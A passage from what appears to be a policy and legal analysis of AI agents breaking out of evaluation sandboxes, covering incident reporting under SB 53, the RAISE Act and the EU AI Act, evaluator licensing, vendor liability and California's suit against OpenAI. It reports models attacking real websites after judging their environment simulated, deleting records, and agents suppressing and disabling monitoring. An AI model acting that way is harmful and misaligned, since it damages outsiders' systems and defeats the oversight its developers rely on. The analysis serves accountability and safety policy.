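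The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants labs to log cases of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably through outside researchers or at least with their review. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally and documented dozens of incidents across the companies, which suggests that labs would have many cases to log. Reviewing the companies together can also reveal a shared problem that four separate reviews would treat as isolated.

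Cost is a reasonable objection to all these plans. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of computing in six days, excluding staff time. A large lab can afford that, but a small developer probably can't, which is a good reason to tie the depth of an audit to how dangerous the model is. The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix with money. While six METR employees are working inside Anthropic, for example, they aren't available to Google.

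### Should evaluators need a licence?

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Their other objections included how hard the bill would make it for the government to block a dangerous model.

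Without licensing, a lab could satisfy a legal duty to get an outside evaluation by hiring an inexperienced or friendly firm. A licensing body could require evidence of skill, proper security and freedom from conflicts of interest, and could withdraw a licence after serious misconduct. The public could also complain to it. An evaluator's mistake can damage the systems of people who never hired it, so leaving the choice of evaluator entirely to the lab protects the lab instead of those people.

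One argument against licensing is that requirements suited to large accounting firms could exclude the small non-profits that now do some of the best work. Methods also change quickly, and a licence based on last year's tests might reward evaluators for continuing to use them. A government that dislikes an evaluator's findings could delay renewing the evaluator's licence. Licensing could even reduce scrutiny if labs told unlicensed researchers that they weren't qualified to criticise.

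Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to set standards and certify AI developers. This would have drawn on private expertise, but the bodies might have competed for developers' business by being lenient, so the attorney general would also have had to check their work.

The US government already uses private laboratories, accredited by NIST, to test cryptographic products. A product's maker chooses and pays the laboratory, and a government programme reviews the results before it validates the product. This review matters because letting makers choose their laboratory creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. But it is slow. Some makers have waited more than a year, whereas AI labs release new models every few weeks. To avoid delaying every release, an AI scheme would have to approve evaluators in advance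 and check samples of their work afterwards.

Gujarat's auditors had official approval when they submitted false readings. Irregular had four large labs as clients and experience of government work, so it would probably have qualified for a licence before its environment failed. Both cases suggest that a licence based on credentials would achieve little by itself. The strongest case is for a licence that covers only tests that could harm outsiders, such as those with reduced safeguards, and allows free access for researchers who study public models.

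Applicants for such a licence could take a practical test. Accredited laboratories in other fields regularly receive samples whose contents the accreditor knows, and must report what they find. An AI accreditor could give each applicant a test environment with a hidden internet connection and a few hundred transcripts, one of which records a break-in. A small non-profit could pass as easily as a large firm, and the accreditor could repeat the test every year with different faults.

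## What the law says about reporting and liability

In July 2026, no AI law in California or New York required anyone to tell the government about the break-ins through Irregular's test environment, and it is unclear whether European law did. The owners of the affected systems may be able to sue for their losses. Courts have not yet settled most of the legal questions that would decide such a case, and the rules differ by country and by US state.

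### Who must report, and how fast

California's SB 53, which protects some lab whistleblowers, also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the enacted text.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul thought the original bill was not specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendment aligned the act with California's law.

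The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out voluntary commitments that a provider can adopt to show that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

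| Rules | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models above the computing threshold | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers of such models | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not yet in force |
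| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the act; two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | In force for new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026 |

Irregular has no duty under any of these rules because it tests frontier models but doesn't develop them. In California and New York, any member of the public can also report an incident, so a vendor, a contract worker or the owner of a damaged website could do so voluntarily.

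SB 53 requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the identity of the vendor or the people harmed. California also exempts the reports from public-records requests, and its first annual summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymized. SB 53 does not require the developer or the state to warn the owner of an affected system.

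In California, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the law for ignoring it. New York's attorney general also enforces that state's law, and an injured company cannot sue under it.

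### Would the Irregular incidents have counted?

Most of these definitions describe disasters. The table compares them with what the labs and Irregular have published.

| Definition | What it requires | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: access to a model's weights | Unauthorised access, alteration or theft that causes death or bodily injury | No. Nobody has reported any theft or injury |
| SB 53: catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No. The known damage is far smaller |
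| SB 53: loss of control | Death or bodily injury | No |
| SB 53: deception | The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably not. The models misjudged their surroundings, but no published evidence shows that they deceived their developers |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Broadly California's approach | Probably not, for the same reasons |
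| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Possibly, because one model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| EU code | Adds a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including a cyberattack | Probably |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in. It reports that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". The law's exclusion is narrower. It covers only deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and does not apply to the other three definitions of a reportable incident. A hacking test is designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so a model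 that deceived its developer during one could still trigger the duty to report if the risk were great enough.

OpenAI may have had a closer case since then. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in early October the company disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That resembles the fourth Californian definition much more than a break-in at a small website does. The law initially leaves the developer to judge whether it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Because the reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

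The earlier version of New York's law came closer to covering the Irregular incidents than the amended one does. It covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the ...", according to Mondaq's summary, *New York's RAISE Act*. A model that attacked a real company after its instructions described a simulation could arguably have met that description. Unless a regulator read the reference to critical harm strictly, a model that booked the wrong flight could have met it too, which gives some support to Hochul's complaint about vagueness.

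#### The European exception for testing

The EU's definition is the broadest of those in force in July, but the AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Some of the models in the Irregular incidents were unreleased. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which under the act means planned trials outside a laboratory. It is unsettled whether a test that reaches the real world by accident counts. A regulator could argue that the exemption should not cover an attack on a working company, and a lab could answer that it planned only a laboratory test.

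The duty is clearer for a model already on sale, although a regulator would still have to decide whether the damage was serious. The Commission could not have imposed a fine in July because its powers over these models began on 2 August, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It had already published a form for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

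Each of these deadlines, like a notice deadline in a contract, starts only when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic had identified three incidents by 24 July. If all the rules had covered them, the deadlines would have been 27 July in New York, 29 July under the code's five-day rule for cyberattacks, and 8 August in California. The California deadline would have fallen more than a week after Anthropic published its account.

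The organisations that Claude entered may have had a firmer legal duty to report than Anthropic or Irregular did. Data-breach laws in California and the EU require a company to notify people or regulators when an intruder obtains certain personal data it holds. In the EU, the company usually has 72 hours after learning of the breach to tell the regulator. But an organisation that hasn't noticed an intruder can't report the breach until somebody tells it.

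### What labs must disclose about evaluators

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties to assess that risk. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It doesn't have to name the evaluators, publish their contracts or disclose that a test went wrong. A system card can include this summary, so the cards OpenAI and Anthropic already publish may satisfy this requirement with little extra work.

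Giving a vendor an unreleased model to test does not trigger the disclosure, because the law's definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for evaluation. This exclusion makes sense, since a lab can't publish the results of a test before running it. But the public may learn nothing about a test of a model the lab never releases, such as Anthropic's research model that scanned 9,000 targets.

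The framework could matter more than the incident reports, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face the same $1 million penalty even if no one was harmed. If a lab promised in its framework to verify that outside tests were isolated and then relied on the vendor's word, the attorney general could sue. That gives labs a reason to write vague frameworks, although SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which might protect a risk rating like the "very low" that Anthropic gave in February, if the company had honestly overlooked part of the risk.

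New York's amended act follows the Californian model. The EU code requires more detail about the choice of evaluator. A signatory must explain to the AI Office why it chose its independent evaluators, or justify using none, and must share the evaluators' available reports where confidentiality allows. Most of this information goes to the regulator rather than the public.

### When a lab answers for its vendor

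An employer normally has to pay for harm that its staff carelessly cause at work. If one of Irregular's engineers carelessly left a connection open, Irregular would be liable for the resulting harm. Under the common law of the United States and England, the lab that hired Irregular as an independent contractor normally would not be liable. A contractor decides how to do its work, so courts expect it to take the precautions, buy the insurance and include the cost in its price. But courts look at the real relationship, and a lab that directed the vendor's engineers in detail might not be able to rely on a contract that called the vendor independent.

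A lab is still liable for its own negligence, such as hiring a vendor without checking its competence, giving it unsafe instructions or failing to use the control it has kept over the work. Someone suing Anthropic could point out that its prompts set no limits on scope, that it had removed the models' usual safeguards and that nobody stopped runs lasting more than a day. Anthropic could reply that Irregular was an experienced specialist and that Anthropic's main rivals also trusted it. That defence would be weaker for a new incident today than it was in April 2026, because labs now know how such a test can go wrong.

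#### Unusually dangerous work

In the 1860s the English mill owner John Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and didn't seal them properly. When Rylands filled the reservoir, the water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but in 1868 the House of Lords made him pay because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

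English courts have since narrowed this rule and tied it closely to land. American courts apply a related rule to uncommon activities, such as blasting, that stay highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. In those cases the client can be liable without being at fault.

The American rule fits the Irregular incidents poorly, because a simple check of the network would have removed most of the danger. The rule is more likely to cover a test that deliberately gives a hacking model internet access, or a test of models that can find a way out of a sealed environment, as OpenAI's did. Courts usually apply the rule to physical harm, and it is also unsettled whether altered data counts.

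American courts also recognise a less extreme category. A client may have to pay if the work carries a special danger without particular precautions and the contractor carelessly fails to take them. Testing a hacking model without safeguards on a network that isn't sealed off fits this description fairly well. A lab would probably object that courts developed the rule for building sites and similar work, and that harm to a stranger's database is very different from a wall collapsing.

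#### Duties a client cannot hand over

Some duties remain with the client even if it hires a competent firm to perform them. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a California driver had a mechanic overhaul her brakes. The mechanic did the job badly, and about three months later the brakes failed and her car hit another. The driver had no reason to suspect the brakes, but the state's supreme court held that she could not delegate her duty to keep them in working order.

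An injured website owner might argue that isolating a dangerous model is a similar duty because the isolation, like brakes, protects strangers who have no say in who maintains it. But the court in *Maloney* relied partly on safety rules for car brakes in California's vehicle code, and no comparable statute sets out how to isolate an AI test. Until a court or legislature decides this, a lab can't know whether hiring a specialist transfers the duty.

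#### Proving the loss

The owner must also prove that the carelessness caused a loss the law recognises. Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both the Anthropic and the OpenAI cases, the party behind the incident held the main records. An owner can demand those records in a lawsuit, but must first know there is somebody to sue.

The way the harm happened can also complicate a claim. Mythos 5's harmful package took login details from a security firm that had installed it to look for malware. The lab could argue that the firm should have kept those details away from its scanner, and a court might reduce the damages for that reason. The firm would answer that its job was to protect people from packages like this one.

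American courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, local businesses sued for the income they had lost when residents moved away. California's supreme court ruled against them in 2019 because they had suffered no injury or property damage. If a model deletes a database, the database's owner is in a better position than those businesses, but might still have to persuade the court that data is property.

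### Why computer-misuse law fits badly

Accessing someone else's computer without permission is a crime in most countries. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access without authorisation. The basic offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised.

These laws clearly cover a criminal who deliberately uses software to attack a bank, because the criminal intends the attack. In the Irregular tests, the people involved intended the models to attack imaginary companies on a sealed network, and no one has shown that any of them intended a model to enter a real website. The model chose the real target, but a court cannot convict a model because it is not a person.

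KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately carried out the Hugging Face attack. Chaudhry said that would likely be a criminal violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The comparison shows how serious the attack was, but in the real case no human deliberately decided to carry it out.

The difficulty would remain if the law treated a model's stated beliefs like a person's. Anthropic told Congress, as Casar quotes it, that Mythos 5 recognised that publishing its package would be a real attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that the environment was simulated. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the model relied partly on the year, 2026, which it found suspicious, and partly on security certificates it did not recognise. It assumed that the scanners that installed the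 package were actors in the exercise. A human tester who honestly believed all this would not have intended to enter a real company's system. A prosecutor would try to show that the tester had deliberately avoided learning the truth, which some courts treat as knowledge.

Claude Opus 4.7 treated its real target as part of the exercise. A person who believed that would intend to gain access but would not know that the access was unauthorised, so the second requirement of the British offence would not be met.

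Both countries punish some reckless damage to computers, but the main offences still require that the defendant meant to gain access or knew the act was unauthorised. A lab that ran the same test again, knowing that the connection was open and that its model was likely to attack, would face a much greater risk of prosecution. How likely the attack would have to be is unsettled.

The US statute also allows some victims to sue for compensation, typically if they lost at least $5,000. They must prove a violation, and the statute expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software. An affected company would therefore more naturally bring an ordinary negligence claim. Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether the police had contacted them about computer-misuse offences, and whether any affected organisation was considering legal action. None answered either question.

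### An injured shop and two firms

Suppose a lab's model breaks into an online shop during a vendor's test in California. Repairing the shop's systems costs $400,000, and the shop loses $500,000 in sales while it is closed. For simplicity, assume the court accepts the full $900,000.

Under the contract, the vendor indemnifies the lab for any failure of isolation, up to $250,000, and the lab can claim nothing more from the vendor. The vendor can raise $600,000, including its insurance.

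The shop can sue both firms. If both were careless, California law allows it to collect its whole financial loss from either one, and it will probably choose the lab because the lab can pay. The lab then claims $250,000 from the vendor under the indemnity. The table shows this outcome and three others.

| The court finds | Shop receives | Lab finally pays | Vendor finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
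| Both firms were careless | $900,000 | $650,000 | $250,000 |
| Only the vendor was careless, and no exception applies | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Only the vendor was careless, but the lab could not delegate the duty | $900,000 | $650,000 | $250,000 |
| Neither firm was careless | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the second row, the vendor pays $600,000 although its contract contains a $250,000 limit. The shop never agreed to that limit, so the vendor can't use it against the shop. The lab likewise couldn't refuse to pay the shop because the vendor had promised to cover such losses. That promise, an indemnity, determines which firm bears the cost after one of them has paid. It doesn't reduce what they owe the shop, and the lab can't use it to recover money that the vendor doesn't have.

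The limit can also override the court's division of fault. If the court put 60% of the fault on the vendor and 40% on the lab, the lab could normally ask the vendor for $540,000, but under this contract it gets only $250,000. In some other states, each firm would owe the shop only its own share, so the shop would have to collect $360,000 from the lab and $540,000 from the vendor, and would bear the loss if either went bankrupt.

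Everyone behaves the same way in the second and third rows. The only difference is the law on delegation, which shifts $650,000 onto the lab and gives the shop another $300,000. The unsettled question about isolation therefore matters more to an injured outsider than most of the contract's wording.

A shop with a loss of $20,000 would have the same rights but probably couldn't use them, because its lawyers would cost more than it could win. Few affected websites are likely to sue a lab unless the damage is large or several can join in one case.

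### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The case may decide whether a lab can be liable to the public for testing a model unsafely, which matters whether the lab or a vendor runs the test. It won't decide when a lab is liable for a vendor's actions, because in this case OpenAI ran the test itself.

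The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general alleges that the company refused to provide details of all these incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

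*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other alleged targets, including the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some of the agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent investigation and the company's stronger safeguards. A court may give OpenAI credit for these when it decides what to order. But arguing that other labs face the same problem is a weak defence to a claim of carelessness, because a whole industry can be careless. The argument also tends to support the allegation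 that the danger was foreseeable.

#### Two older laws

The state relies on public nuisance and on its Unfair Competition Law, both far older than SB 53. SB 53 allows this, because its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A lab can therefore still face other claims over an event that falls outside SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

A public nuisance is something that harms or obstructs a considerable number of people at once, such as a polluted river. States have tried to extend the idea to dangerous products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to clean up lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids. Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing endangers the public as a whole, not just the companies its agents entered, and the long list of targets should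 help.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people by describing its experiments as strictly controlled. It seeks $2,500 for each violation, along with an injunction and the surrender of profits. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, the penalty would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

That would mean little to OpenAI, but courts can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for hundreds of thousands of violations in its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Any penalties against OpenAI would go to public authorities, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

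This part of the case suggests that a lab risks making a misleading statement if it assures the public that its outside tests are isolated when it has only the vendor's word for this, even though the lab didn't run the tests.

### Questions from Congress

Representative Greg Casar has written to Anthropic about Irregular's tests. Anthropic answered his first letter on 24 August with the dates of the incidents and an account of Mythos 5's reasoning, but left out the logs that outsiders would need to test its claim about its public safeguards. On 2 September, Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions and set a deadline of 15 September.

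Some of the missing answers would matter in a negligence case. Casar asked whether anyone had warned Anthropic of such an incident, and whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July. A firm that had ignored a warning would find it hard to argue that the break-ins were unforeseeable. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams saw its models' unauthorised communication in late May but did not escalate it.

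Casar also asked how often Anthropic's internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, and whether the company could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later Anthropic disclosed the January incident. Its September assessment also gave results from follow-up experiments that the reply to Congress had mentioned with little detail.

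Anthropic could legally decline to answer a letter like Casar's, because a congressional committee can issue a subpoena but an individual member cannot. It may have had a legal reason for caution, since anything it admitted to Congress could be used in a lawsuit.

### Should developers pay without fault?

In the last row of the table, the shop lost $900,000 and received nothing because neither firm had been careless. Strict liability would change that result, because a victim would have to prove that the model caused the damage but not that anyone did anything wrong.

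The draft SAFE AI Act, one of three major proposals in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it was still a discussion draft in early December, with one Republican backer. Covering unintended actions would address the main weakness of computer-misuse law. How much further the rule would go depends on the final wording, especially on whether victims would still have to prove carelessness. Making the developer liable would also let a shop that was harmed claim from the lab without working out what the vendor had done. Another bill, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

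The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that incidents with AI agents have since renewed calls for such a law, including for harm done during testing. A separate directive will extend strict liability for defective products to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. That directive won't help a business whose database a model has damaged, because only individuals can claim and it excludes data used for professional purposes. It may not cover harm done during testing either, because a model still under test may not be on the market.

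#### The effect on testing

The main objection to strict liability is that it would discourage safety testing, which protects people who never pay for it. A lab that was liable for every accident might run fewer tests or choose less realistic ones. A small vendor might leave the business or fail to find insurance.

A rough calculation shows whom this would affect most. At Anthropic's average of one break-in per 23,500 runs, and with the shop's loss of $900,000 each time, the expected damage is

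$900,000 / 23,500 ≈ $38 per run

For a batch of 5,000 runs, it comes to about $191,000, which is small for a company preparing a major release but could take up most of a vendor's fee. The figure is only a guide, because the loss it assumes is invented and the real risk varies greatly between tests. It suggests that strict liability would threaten vendors much more than labs, which is a reason to make the lab strictly liable and let it recover an agreed amount from the vendor.

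Supporters of strict liability can also reply that someone bears the cost of the damage under either rule, and without liability it is the website owner. A lab that expected to pay would have a reason to check the network before each batch and to drop tests that taught it little. Skipping safety tests would not protect the lab from liability if the same rule covered released models, because an untested model could do more damage to far more people. This reply is convincing for tests with reduced safeguards, where the lab chooses the risk and the outsider can't see it. It is weaker if the law makes labs pay for accidents in testing but not for harm after release, since a lab could then save money by testing less.

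Liability might also discourage labs from looking for accidents. Under strict liability, each incident that a lab discovered by searching its own records, as Anthropic did, could lead to a claim it might otherwise never have faced. European regulators have tried to reduce a similar fear about official reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. An injured company could still try to use the reported facts in court.

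A legislature could address this by reducing government penalties for a lab that promptly searched its records and warned the victims, while still requiring the lab to compensate them for their losses. It could also increase penalties for a lab that destroyed its logs or hid its findings. A lab could still avoid the penalty for hiding findings by never searching, so the law would also have to require the search.
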